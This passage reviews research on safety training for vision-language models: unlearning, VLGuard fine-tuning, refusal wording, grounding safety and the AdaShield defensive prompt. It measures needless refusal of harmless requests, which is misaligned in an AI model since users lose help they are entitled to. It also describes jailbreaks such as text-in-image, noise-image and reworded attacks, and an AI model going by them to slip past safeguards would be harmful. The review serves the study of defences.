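ℓ_RMU = average of ‖M_θ(x) − c·v‖²

M_θ(x) is the model's hidden state for a harmful input x at a chosen layer, v is a random vector, and c is a scaling constant. The double bars measure distance, so training moves the hidden state towards a meaningless target and leaves the later layers with little useful information. Chen and colleagues use layers 4, 5 and 6 and set c to 10.

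For RMU, each x is a harmful question joined to a harmful answer. The answers came from the original LLaVA models, and Llama-2-13B-Chat picked the most harmful ones. RMU therefore requires harmful text but no refusals. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing all features alike, when harmful and harmless knowledge may overlap inside the model.

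Protecting the harmless knowledge is the job of ℓ_r. Unlearning in text-only models normally relies on a single term for this, but Chen and colleagues found that VLMs often became unstable or collapsed. They therefore use two:

ℓ_r = ℓ_ft + α × ℓ_match

The first term is LLaVA's ordinary training loss. The second keeps the model close to its starting copy on harmless examples. For RMU, this term is the squared distance between the current and original hidden states. For NPO, it is the NPO loss with the ratio inverted, so the loss rises if harmless text becomes less likely. α is 1 for both methods, and γ is 1.2 for RMU and 1.0 for NPO. The retained data combines LLaVA's training examples with VLGuard's safe pairs.

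The argument that unlearning avoids the shortcut is reasonable but not conclusive. "Share" still occurs only in VLGuard's unsafe requests, and "what" opens most of its safe ones. A model could learn to scramble its hidden states whenever a request starts with "share", without learning anything about harm. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this happens.

### How the methods compare

Chen and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 with each loss, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Their baselines were mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard, post-hoc fine-tuning on VLGuard, and a LLaVA trained from the start on data that an automatic filter had stripped of unsafe items.

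The table gives their percentages for the fully trained 7B models. A reworded harmful request counts as answered if any of its three rewordings draws an unsafe response. The last column averages accuracy on four ordinary tests of visual question answering: VQAv2, TextVQA, ScienceQA and VizWiz.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful answered, original wording | Harmful answered, reworded | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, opening with "share" | Visual question answering |
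|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 64.1 |
| Filtered data | 65.66 | 90.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 64.4 |
| Mixed | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 | 64.3 |
| Post-hoc | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 | 63.3 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 | 62.9 |

Filtering did not help here. Unlearned models were slightly less safe than fine-tuned ones on the original requests but much safer on the reworded ones. Unlearning seems to leave some of the shortcut in place, since the RMU model's refusals of the 558 harmless questions still rose from about 7 to 42 when the questions began with "share".

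The abstract of *Safety Mirage* states that unlearning cuts attack success by up to 60.27% and unnecessary rejections by over 84.20%. Both figures are percentage-point differences that apply only after the rewording, and they come from different models and baselines. For the fully trained 13B model, the attack success rate was 69.23% with post-hoc fine-tuning and 8.96% with RMU, a difference of 60.27 points. For the 7B model in the table, the unnecessary rejection rate was 91.76% with the mixed version and 7.56% with RMU, a difference of 84.20 points.

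The first figure is the best case for RMU. Across the models and training methods, its smallest advantage over VLGuard fine-tuning on the same test was still 31.9 points.

Unlearning's advantage shrinks outside VLGuard. On SPA-VL's harmful requests, the 7B post-hoc model answered 13.58% in the original wording and 32.96% after rewording, compared with 17.73% and 22.64% for RMU. Chen and colleagues also tried an automatically optimised text attack that does not depend on VLGuard's wording. It succeeded on 4.07% of requests with the post-hoc model and 2.26% with RMU. The attack was not strong, raising the original model's rate only from 64.25% to 72.90%. But the result suggests that unlearning helps mostly by weakening the shortcut, rather than by increasing resistance to attacks in general.

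RMU lowered accuracy on all four tests of ordinary questions, but only by 1.2 points on average and 1.8 at most. A team could avoid this loss by using less safety data. With a random tenth of the data, RMU averaged 64.3, slightly above the original model, and answered 22.12% of the reworded harmful requests, still less than half the post-hoc rate.

### Irrelevant answers in place of refusals

The unlearned models refuse harmful requests much less often than the post-hoc model. Chen and colleagues sorted responses to VLGuard's harmful requests, in their original wording, into unsafe, irrelevant and refused. The post-hoc model refused 99.77% of the requests. The RMU model refused only 4.75% and gave irrelevant responses to 93.96%. The NPO model refused 51.09% and gave irrelevant responses to 46.42%. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the NPO model refuses so often when its loss contains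 no refusals. Perhaps some of the base model's refusals resurface once its usual responses become less likely.

An irrelevant answer is harder for a user to interpret than a refusal because it gives no reason and looks like a malfunction. If the model misclassifies a harmless request as harmful, the user would not know to rephrase it.

It also makes the safety figures depend heavily on the scoring. A search for refusal phrases, as Zong and colleagues used, would count about 95% of the RMU model's responses as successful attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore had another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judge every response that was not a refusal, and they counted a response as unsafe if the judge found it relevant. But their instructions define relevance by the quality of the answer rather than its harm. A relevant answer is detailed, well organised and clear, and an irrelevant one is vague, poorly written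 or nonsensical. A short, clumsy answer with dangerous content could therefore pass as safe. Unlearning tends to make answers clumsy, so this scoring could make it look safer than it is.

The over-refusal result has a more serious problem, because the 7.56% is the share of harmless requests that the RMU model refused, and this model rarely refuses anything, even harmful requests. If the word "share" triggers the unlearned behaviour, the model will probably give an irrelevant answer, which the refusal rate would miss. The breakdown into three kinds of response covers only harmful requests. The visual question answering scores show that the model still handles normal questions, but those tests don't include the rephrased ones. So refusals fell by 84.20 points, but we don't know how many of the requests no longer refused received a useful answer.

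### Text-only unlearning, and why it transferred to images

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that unlearning on text alone protects a VLM against attacks that use images. Zong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that text-only safety fine-tuning gave little such protection.

Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the language model, using LoRA, and minimised a loss with three terms:

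−0.5 × ℓ_harm + ℓ_refuse + ℓ_keep

The first term is gradient ascent on harmful answers. The second trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, and the third keeps its output on ordinary questions close to the original model's. Because the second term uses refusal labels, the model could also learn a shortcut like the one in VLGuard.

Llama Guard scored the responses to two sets of image attacks. On Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs manipulated images with innocuous-looking text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 75.69% to 7.52%. On a subset of JailBreakV, a mixed collection of attacks, it fell from 37.5% to 1.79%. Accuracy on VQAv2 hardly changed (68.17% to 68.54%). Training took 2.21 hours on one GPU, compared with about 14 hours for the versions trained on images.

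Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that training on images adds nothing, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of images. Unlearning on FigStep, a small set in a single format, did much worse on Jailbreak in Pieces (28.47%) than unlearning on text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV images reached 7.86%, almost the same as text-only unlearning. They themselves say that the coverage of harms matters much more than whether the data includes images.

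They also did not run text-only *fine-tuning*, so they cannot show that unlearning made the transfer possible. They argue that fine-tuning makes a model memorise particular prompts and refusals, while gradient ascent steers it away from harmful text whatever the prompt looks like. In their view, the unlearned model can still turn back after producing a few harmful words. They support this with a few sample responses.

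Hu and colleagues found that the written queries in such benchmarks often reveal the harm in the picture, which probably explains some of the transfer. In one of the image requests that Chakraborty and colleagues print, the user asks how to get the pictured objects onto a plane undetected, which sounds suspicious even without the picture.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated text-only unlearning with the same three-term loss and tested it on FigStep, where the harmful words are in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 86% to 1%, whereas text-only fine-tuning had barely affected the same attack on the same model. InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, two VLMs that connect images to the language model in different ways, also ended below 5%.

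Chakraborty and colleagues expected unlearning on text to transfer to images because all of a VLM's input passes through its language model. Experiments by Balaji and colleagues support this for the reverse direction. Unlearning on images carried over to text when it changed the language model, but not when it changed only the image encoder or the connecting layers. However, text-only fine-tuning also changes the language model, so a shared language model cannot explain why only one of the methods transferred.

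The harmless data may be a more likely explanation. Zong et al. mixed their text-only refusals with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training set, most of which pair a picture with a helpful answer, so a picture almost always meant that the model should comply. This would be another spurious correlation, like the one with the word "what". To preserve ordinary abilities, Chakraborty et al. and Balaji et al. used only text questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so their training never linked pictures with answering.

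The unlearning loss may also matter, and the harmful examples differed. Fine-tuning a VLM on text-only refusals and text-only helpful examples, then testing it on FigStep, would help separate these explanations. None of the three papers includes this experiment.

The transfer seems shallow. Balaji and colleagues gave the text-unlearned models 90 new text-in-image requests in 11 styles. LLaVA failed to refuse 69.2% of them, as measured by a search for refusal phrases, though Llama Guard rated only 16.3% of LLaVA's responses unsafe.

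The true rate probably lies between the two. The phrase search counts broken, repetitive text as a successful attack, so the paper's claim that most of the unlearned behaviour comes back is too strong. But Llama Guard missed 74% of the responses from unlearned models that three human annotators judged unsafe, in a sample drawn from across the experiments.

The same doubt applies to CrossInf, the remedy that Balaji and colleagues propose. It estimates which parts of the language model most affect behaviour in both text and images, and applies unlearning only to those parts. Llama Guard then rated none of the three models' responses to the 90 requests unsafe, but LLaVA still failed to refuse 47.1%. Balaji and colleagues also chose how much of each model to change using results on the same 90 requests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

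## Later fine-tuning recipes: different answers, different data, different layers

Chen and colleagues' unlearning losses don't require written refusals. Most later work kept VLGuard's basic method but changed the requests, the answers, or the part of the model that training updates.

### Refusals attached to ordinary questions

Collecting harmful requests and writing good refusals took the most work in building VLGuard. Wang and colleagues tested whether either is necessary. In one run they replaced the dataset's harmful pictures with random harmless ones, and in another they replaced every refusal with a single stock sentence. LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused every FigStep request after either change. The exception among their four models was a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama-3-8B, which answered 38.4% of FigStep requests after the pictures were replaced.

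They then removed all harmful content from the training data. They took 2,000 harmless items from LLaVA-Med, a set of questions about biomedical images, and replaced each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with the usual 5,000 LLaVA examples, so 28.57% of the training data taught the model to refuse reasonable medical questions. The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered, measured by searching its responses for refusal phrases.

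| Training | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.37 | 100.00 | 24.5 | 92.0 |
| VLGuard | 0.18 | 0.00 | 3.5 | 77.2 |
| Refused medical questions | 5.60 | 0.20 | 18.0 | 90.4 |

Fine-tuning on the medical refusals stopped nearly all the image attacks and made the model refuse very few safe XSTest questions. It was much less effective against unsafe text-only requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety content in the data.

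They argue that if the model had learned only how often to refuse, it would now refuse about 29% of all requests. Instead, it refused nearly every attack and kept its accuracy on ScienceQA and VizWiz, so they conclude that it must already have been able to recognise harm. In their view, image training leaves the base model's judgement intact but adds a compliance bias, a tendency to comply with any request that includes an image.

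The model may instead have learned to refuse requests that look unlike LLaVA's own training data, because all the refusals came from one dataset and all the helpful answers from another. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench requests look very different from that training data. The model also refused 116 of 1,000 ordinary requests from MMInstruct, another image instruction dataset, compared with 10 after VLGuard training. Wang and colleagues attribute these refusals to the many image-description questions in LLaVA-Med, which would also fit the result. The steady VizWiz score shows that the model doesn't refuse everything unfamiliar, but finding out how much it understands would require testing it on harmless requests in the FigStep format.

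A further experiment suggests that harmful examples do matter. Wang and colleagues mixed the arbitrary refusals into LLaVA's full second training stage, at 2% and 5% of the data. At either share, the model still answered more than 99% of FigStep requests and about 60% of MM-SafetyBench. They conclude that the share of refusals was too small. But in Zong and colleagues' mixed training, VLGuard stopped every FigStep attack while making up only 0.3% of the same stage's data. Refusals with no harmful content seem to work only when they make up a large share of the data, and the MMInstruct result shows that a large share can have drawbacks.

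### Dropping the apology

Wang and colleagues' substitute refusals all opened with an apology, whatever reason followed. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this opening causes many of the needless refusals, at least in text-only models. Kim and Kim took the base versions of four models, which had no instruction training, and fine-tuned each on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples.

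Each safety answer consisted of a refusal statement and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim had a language model rearrange, remove or rewrite these parts while the requests stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B then answered. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests, and OKTest is another set of safe questions with dangerous-sounding words.

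| Training answer | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful | XSTest, safe | OKTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Refusal statement alone | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Refusal statement in 15 wordings, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
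| Rationale alone | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested action | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

In one of their examples, the model trained on full refusals apologised and declined when asked how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on rationales gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the rationale-trained model replied that this is illegal and dangerous.

Thanking the user did nearly as much damage as apologising, although thanks are not a refusal. So the problem seems to be less what the opening means than that it is always the same. If every answer to a harmful request starts with the same words, the model only has to learn when to produce them, and a risky-sounding term in the question is an easy cue. Kim and Kim checked which words most affected the model's response to 79 safe XSTest questions. These were risky-sounding words in 48 cases after training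 on full refusals, and in none after training on rationales alone.

They also tried adding the refusal statement only to answers about requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". Compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while most other questions were unaffected. For questions about money, the effect was less specific than they suggest. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% with the matching word, but it also fell to 42% with each of the other four words.

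The models were slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct, where compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. On four benchmarks of jailbreak-style requests, the models trained on rationales alone did about as well on average as those trained on full refusals.

None of these experiments used images. The models also started without safety training and became far more cautious than a repaired LLaVA, which answers about four in five safe XSTest questions. A VLM therefore has less to gain. Still, VLGuard's refusals have the same two parts, and Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on stray words in models trained on those refusals. Deleting the apologies from VLGuard and training again would take little effort. The evaluation would need an LLM judge, like the one Kim and Kim used, because the new answers would contain no refusal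 phrases to search for.

The idea also works to some extent without training. Kim and Kim put two safety examples in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt. The model answered 52% of safe XSTest questions when the examples contained full refusals and 81% when they contained only rationales.

### Answers that reason about the picture

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, ran the nearest equivalent experiment on VLMs. They kept VLGuard's harmful inputs and used a much larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, to write new answers that analyse why the input is unsafe and then respond safely. The new answers differ in far more than their opening words, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the apology.

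They tested the result on MSSBench, which pairs a harmless question with two pictures, one that makes the situation safe and one that makes it dangerous. The model should help in the first case and give a warning in the second. GPT-4o judged the responses. The last column of the table shows accuracy on MMT-Bench questions that involve several images.

| Model | Training | Safe situations, correct | Unsafe situations, correct | Several-image questions, correct |
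|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 99.23 | 4.98 | 62.90 |
| | VLGuard | 64.37 | 62.07 | 45.79 |
| | VLGuard, reasoned answers | 91.19 | 22.99 | 61.75 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 99.67 | 3.00 | 60.70 |
| | VLGuard | 63.33 | 60.33 | 58.68 |
| | VLGuard, reasoned answers | 88.33 | 35.44 | 59.67 |

Standard VLGuard training made both models fail more than a third of the safe situations, and it lowered Qwen2-VL's score on ordinary questions about several images by 17 points. Ding and colleagues read the failures and found that most began with "I'm sorry", so the model was refusing questions it could still answer.

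The mere presence of an image seems to trigger many of these refusals. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL refused 17.62% of the safe MSSBench questions as plain text, 32.57% with their pictures, and 42.15% with a blank white image. The effect was weaker in InternVL2.5-8B, which refused 37.95% even without an image. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite effect in an untreated LLaVA, which was much less likely to refuse harmful requests when they came with a blank image.

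Reasoned answers removed most of the needless refusals, but the models also missed many more of the dangerous situations. Refusing most images does not fully explain standard VLGuard's 60% on unsafe situations, though Ding and colleagues dismiss the score as a by-product of those refusals. If a model ignored the situation, its safe and unsafe scores would add up to about 100. With standard VLGuard, they add up to 126 for Qwen2-VL and 124 for InternVL2.5. With reasoned answers, the sums are 114 and 124. On this test, then, reasoned answers made the models less cautious but no better at telling danger from safety.

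Ding and colleagues think the inputs are also at fault, because a model can learn to match a single harmful picture to a refusal without any reasoning. They built a dataset of requests that each combine two pictures, with 4,000 training examples and 2,185 generated test cases. One test case pairs harmless pictures of a camera and a bedroom with a question about using them together, which implies secret filming. Language models wrote the requests, an image generator made the pictures, and people and GPT-4o filtered the results. InternVL2.5-78B wrote training answers that describe the pictures, infer the likely intent, and then respond.

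The recipe, called MIRage, adds only 500 ordinary examples to the 4,000 safety ones, a much smaller proportion than VLGuard needs. On the hardest two-image cases, unsafe responses from InternVL2.5-8B fell from 84.51% to 0.20%, almost always because the model explained the danger rather than simply refusing. GPT-4o, with no extra training, gave unsafe responses to 65.29% of them. But all of these test cases are harmful, so a model that warned about any pair of pictures would also get a near-perfect score. Accuracy on MuirBench, one of the ordinary multi-image tests, rose from 51.35% to 54.15%, which suggests that the fine-tuned model doesn't do this.

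On the single-image MSSBench, MIRage scored 87.67% in safe situations and 40.00% in unsafe ones, slightly better overall than VLGuard with reasoned answers. On SIUO, another test in which harmless words and a harmless picture combine into something dangerous, 71.26% of MIRage's responses were safe, compared with 64.23% of VLGuard's. The two-image data seems to help, though MIRage also had twice as many safety examples.

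MIRage raised average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 0.83 points, but it also added errors in about one in eight of the safe situations in MSSBench. The model had handled 99.67% of those situations correctly before fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues say that MIRage has no trade-offs, which their own MSSBench results contradict.

### Training only the image encoder

The recipes so far teach the language model when to refuse. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) instead trained only the image encoder, using LoRA. (They are a different team from the one behind the medical refusals.) They were concerned about image noise, since even faint random noise that no attacker had optimised raised the share of toxic responses from InternVL2-8B from 50.5% to 57.2%.

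Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, contains 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard. The other half come from a text-only safety dataset, and the researchers paired 500 of these with random photographs so that the image is unrelated to the request. They used GPT-4V to expand the answers in the ordinary examples because short answers in existing datasets had made fine-tuned models worse. During training, they added noise of varying strength to 70% of the images. Three passes through the data took about three hours on one A100 processor.

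The table compares the result with VLGuard training. MM-Vet tests general image understanding. The toxicity columns are based on 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They show the percentage of responses that an automatic classifier scored above 0.5 on any kind of toxicity.

| Model | Training | MM-Vet | Toxic, clean image | Toxic, noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None | 59.9 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
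| | VLGuard | 42.9 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 33.0 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| | VLGuard | 28.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 26.7 | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| | VLGuard | 17.5 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

VLGuard training lowered InternVL2-8B's MM-Vet score by 17 points. (The paper prints the drop as 7.0, but the scores beside it differ by 17.0.) Wang, Zuo and colleagues describe the trained model as over-defensive, which fits the apologies that Ding and colleagues found. But MM-Vet does not distinguish refusals from poor answers, and another likely cause is that the 5,000 helpfulness examples came from LLaVA's training set, so they were new to InternVL2. LLaVA, which they suited, lost only 4.2 points. Yi-VL-6B had a similar problem when trained on the medical refusals. Its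 VizWiz accuracy fell from 66.20% to 47.91% when the ordinary examples also came from LLaVA.

Robust-VLGuard did better on most of these measures, but it also used different safety examples, better ordinary examples and noisy images. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training the encoder. A fair test would use the same data to train the language model in one run and the encoder in another.

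Encoder-only training also cannot restore refusals that the model has lost on plain text, because a request without an image never passes through the encoder. For the same reason, the 500 safety examples that Wang, Zuo and colleagues kept as text only should have no effect on the encoder, unless their code supplies a dummy image.

Tolerance of random noise does not protect the model from images that an attacker has optimised. Such images raised the toxic share for the repaired InternVL2-8B from 29.9% to 70.6%. To counter them, the researchers first pass each image through a diffusion model, which adds a little noise and then partly removes it. At a low setting, this turns the attacker's pattern into something close to random noise, which the repaired encoder can handle, and the toxic share fell to 33.4%. The full defence therefore requires extra computation for every image, in addition to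 the one-off fine-tuning.

### When the answer is a location

Newer VLMs can respond to a request by marking a point or a box on the image, which is called visual grounding. Software agents can click on the point and robots can move towards it, so a harmful reply may turn into an action before anyone reads it. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that refuse harmful questions also refuse harmful grounding requests. They built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair share an image and a purpose, but one asks for an answer in words and the other asks for a location.

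They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that the five models refused.

| Type of harm | Pairs | Refused as a question | Refused as a grounding request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (VLSU) | 659 | 62.9 | 19.4 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ-V) | 14,578 | 75.9 | 16.7 |
| Physical danger around robots (Asimov-2.0) | 164 | 43.8 | 12.7 |

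Every model refused fewer grounding requests in every category. On direct harm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap of the five (93.6% against 74.1%). VisionReasoner-7B had the largest gap in any category, on stereotypes (86.1% against 0.6%). In the reasoning it writes before answering, VisionReasoner argued for refusing 64.5% of the stereotype requests, but it still drew a box for more than 99% of them.

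A system prompt telling the model not to help with dangerous or unethical requests raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on direct-harm grounding requests from 9.7% to 31.0%, which did not close the gap. A longer version, which let the model refuse by returning dummy coordinates, raised the rate to 39.5%, but the model then also refused 43.7% of harmless questions from the same source, up from none.

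Fine-tuning worked far better. Shayegani and colleagues trained the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B and froze the image encoder, the opposite choice to Robust-VLGuard's. It suits this problem, because the encoder produces the same features whether the user wants an answer or a box. The main training mixture for this model had three parts:

- 120 harmful requests with refusals, 100 of them grounding requests.
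- 1,400 harmless requests close to the subject of the harmful ones, with answers that the model itself had given before training.
- 1,548 ordinary grounding examples, to preserve the model's ability to locate things.

Shayegani and colleagues call the second part self-distilled. They gave each harmless request to the model before fine-tuning it, and kept the answer only if it was correct and not a refusal. This avoids the problem that hurt InternVL2 and Yi-VL, because the answers already match the model's own style and its original training data isn't needed. The method requires a judge to check the answers. They showed that harmless examples are essential, but they did not compare these answers with ones from another source, so it is unclear whether the model has to write the answers itself.

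After training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 96.5% of direct-harm grounding requests and 92.8% of stereotype requests. On the robot requests, a kind of harm absent from the training data, refusals rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. The model refused 97.2% of the robot requests that endangered a person, compared with 59.0% of those that endangered the robot and 64.0% of those that endangered property. Its score on PointArena, a test of ordinary grounding, barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.4%.

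Shayegani and colleagues measured over-refusal more thoroughly than most earlier studies did. They wrote 300 harmless counterparts to the direct-harm requests and made another 300 from the stereotype requests by adding facts that determine the answer, so the model didn't have to judge anyone by appearance. They tested each one as both a question and a grounding request. The trained model refused at most 3.7% of any set.

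They also used MOSSBench, an outside collection of harmless image requests that look dangerous. Refusals there rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, and for VisionReasoner-7B from 2.3% to 13.0%. This is a real drawback, and it barely showed up in their own controls. Standard VLGuard training may be much worse. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *SafeGRPO*, in which that training raised MOSSBench refusals from 21.0% to 95.0% on a reasoning version of the same Qwen model.

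They then removed parts of the mixture to find out what each one does. The table gives the percentage of requests that Qwen3-VL-8B refused.

| Training data | Harmful grounding, VLSU | Harmful questions, VLSU | Harmless grounding, BBQ-V | Harmless requests, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 78.0 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Full mixture | 96.5 | 92.9 | 1.3 | 24.7 |
| Without grounding safety data | 1.8 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
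| Without question safety data | 94.2 | 95.6 | 2.3 | 55.0 |
| Without self-distilled answers | 99.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 91.3 |

"Safety data" here covers both the refusals and the self-distilled answers. When all the safety data took the form of questions, training made the model safer on questions but less safe on grounding. The training set still included 1,548 ordinary grounding examples, none of which called for a refusal, so the model may have learned to always fulfil requests for a bounding box. That would be the same kind of compliance bias that Wang and colleagues attribute to ordinary image training.

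The model's refusals carried over from harmful grounding requests to harmful questions, but it also refused many harmless questions. Without harmless questions in the training mixture, it refused 55.0% of the harmless prompts in MOSSBench. Protecting a new kind of output therefore seems to require both harmful and harmless examples of it, along with harmless examples of the old kind.

The number of refusals can be small. They made up only about 4% of the full mixture, compared with the 29% that Wang and colleagues needed with their medical questions. Qwen3-VL-8B already refused most harmful questions before training, which must have helped, but the difference again suggests that refusals are more effective training examples when the requests are actually harmful.

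The exact percentages depend heavily on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which converted the source datasets into matched requests, checked the self-distilled answers, judged all the responses and was also one of the five models tested. A gap of 31 to 59 points is probably too large to come from judging errors, but a difference of a few points between two versions of the recipe could easily be noise.

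## AdaShield: a written safety prompt and an automatically refined one

Someone who can only send requests to a model that another company runs can't fine-tune it, but can add text to each request. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer vision conference ECCV, uses this added text as a defence. AdaShield-Static adds the same hand-written defensive prompt to every request. AdaShield-Adaptive picks a prompt from a pool written with the help of a second language model.

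The AdaShield paper argues that a safety prompt works on commercial services and saves the computing power and training examples that fine-tuning needs. A service could instead filter the model's responses. A system called MLLM-Protector runs a harm detector over each finished response and corrects the ones it flags, which slows the service down.

AdaShield is designed to defend against text-in-image attacks. Earlier methods could remove faint noise that an attacker had optimised, but they did not remove typed words in plain view.

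FigStep had already proposed a defensive prompt for such attacks, which tells the model to look for text in the image and not to assist if that text is harmful. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried it on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the attack success rate on FigStep fell only from 70.47% to 64.88%. On CogVLM, another open VLM from 2023, the rate fell from 85.19% to 19.54%, but the score on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary image questions, also fell, from 50.0 to 27.4. This left room for a prompt that blocked more attacks and did less harm to performance on ordinary questions.

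### Four rules for the static prompt

AdaShield-Static is a single short paragraph. Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote it according to four rules:

1. **Examine the image.** The prompt tells the model to "examine the image carefully for any text or items" that suggest harmful activity, because that is where these attacks put the harm.
2. **Check step by step.** After the image, the model has to consider the image and the instruction together.
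3. **Name the refusal.** If the content is harmful, the model should answer "I am sorry".
4. **Cover harmless requests.** The prompt ends by telling the model to carry out the user's instruction safely and correctly.

AdaShield describes the second rule as chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. But the prompt doesn't ask for written reasoning and only lists two checks in order. The fourth rule is also oddly worded, because its last sentence opens with "Instead" and doesn't say that it applies only to harmless requests. Read literally, it tells the model to apologise for a harmful request and then carry it out.

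AdaShield tested the rules by comparing the full prompt with weaker variants. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, measured by searching the responses for refusal phrases. The paper calls its set of 1,680 MM-SafetyBench requests QR.

| Prompt | MM-SafetyBench, CogVLM | MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA | FigStep, CogVLM | FigStep, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.62 | 75.75 | 85.19 | 70.47 |
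| Full static prompt | 16.07 | 24.43 | 0.00 | 26.05 |
| Full prompt, no named refusal | 74.67 | 64.61 | 80.77 | 62.09 |
| Image check only | 41.58 | 23.56 | 24.42 | 0.23 |
| Combined check only | 39.41 | 24.56 | 0.23 | 11.63 |
| Short prompt: is the image harmful? | 46.83 | 39.28 | 11.63 | 41.85 |
| Short prompt: is the instruction harmful? | 51.99 | 39.55 | 15.98 | 53.57 |

Specifying the refusal wording mattered most by far. Without it, the prompt only tells the model to refrain from engaging with harmful content, and most attacks succeeded. Some of this gap of 36 to 81 points may come from the scoring, since "I am sorry" is one of the phrases that count as a refusal. But the list also includes "I cannot" and "is illegal", so it should catch most refusals that use other words, and scoring probably doesn't explain most of such a large gap.

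The evidence for examining the image is weaker. The two short prompts differ by one word, and asking the model to check the image instead of the instruction lowered the attack success rate by at most 12 points. It made no real difference for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench. Telling the model what to look for may matter more. The image check in the full prompt mentions text and items, and when it was used alone with LLaVA, 0.23% of FigStep requests got through, compared with 41.85% for the short prompt about the image.

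Checking in two steps helped CogVLM on MM-SafetyBench but hurt LLaVA on FigStep, where either check alone did better than the full prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues defend the full prompt by its average across the four columns, which they report as 16.80%, against 22.45% for the image check alone. They don't mention that the combined check alone averages 18.96%. The results are too uneven to say with much confidence that two steps are better than one, so anyone using such a prompt on a new model would do well to test a few versions.

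AdaShield tested the fourth rule on MM-Vet by deleting the sentence about carrying out the instruction. LLaVA's score fell from 35.2 to 29.8 and CogVLM's from 45.9 to 14.3, so that sentence had prevented most of the damage the prompt would otherwise do to CogVLM's score. It did not do the same for MiniGPT-v2, which scored 14.8 with no defence, 1.4 with the full prompt and 0.5 without the sentence.

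### How the adaptive version writes its prompts

The static prompt was weakest on legal, financial and health questions, where one general guideline gives the model little information. AdaShield-Adaptive therefore collects prompts with topic-specific rules. According to the paper's supplement, *Appendix For AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues used 50 FigStep requests to write the prompts, 20 to validate them and 430 for the final tests. The corresponding numbers for MM-SafetyBench were 156, 76 and 1,448.

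The algorithm needs a second language model, called the defender, for which they used Vicuna-13B. For each training request, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. **Collect a failure.** Send the request to the VLM with the current defensive prompt, which at the start is the static one. If the VLM refuses, go straight to step 5.
2. **Rewrite.** Give the defender the failed prompt, the harmful response, and the name and safety rule of the topic. The defender writes a new prompt and a reason for the change.
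3. **Judge.** Send the request again with the new prompt, and search the response for refusal phrases.
4. **Iterate.** If the response contains none, return the new failure to the defender and ask for another prompt.
5. **Validate and rephrase.** Try the successful prompt on the validation requests and discard it if too many of them get through. Have GPT-4 reword the surviving prompts for variety, and keep the rewordings that still work.
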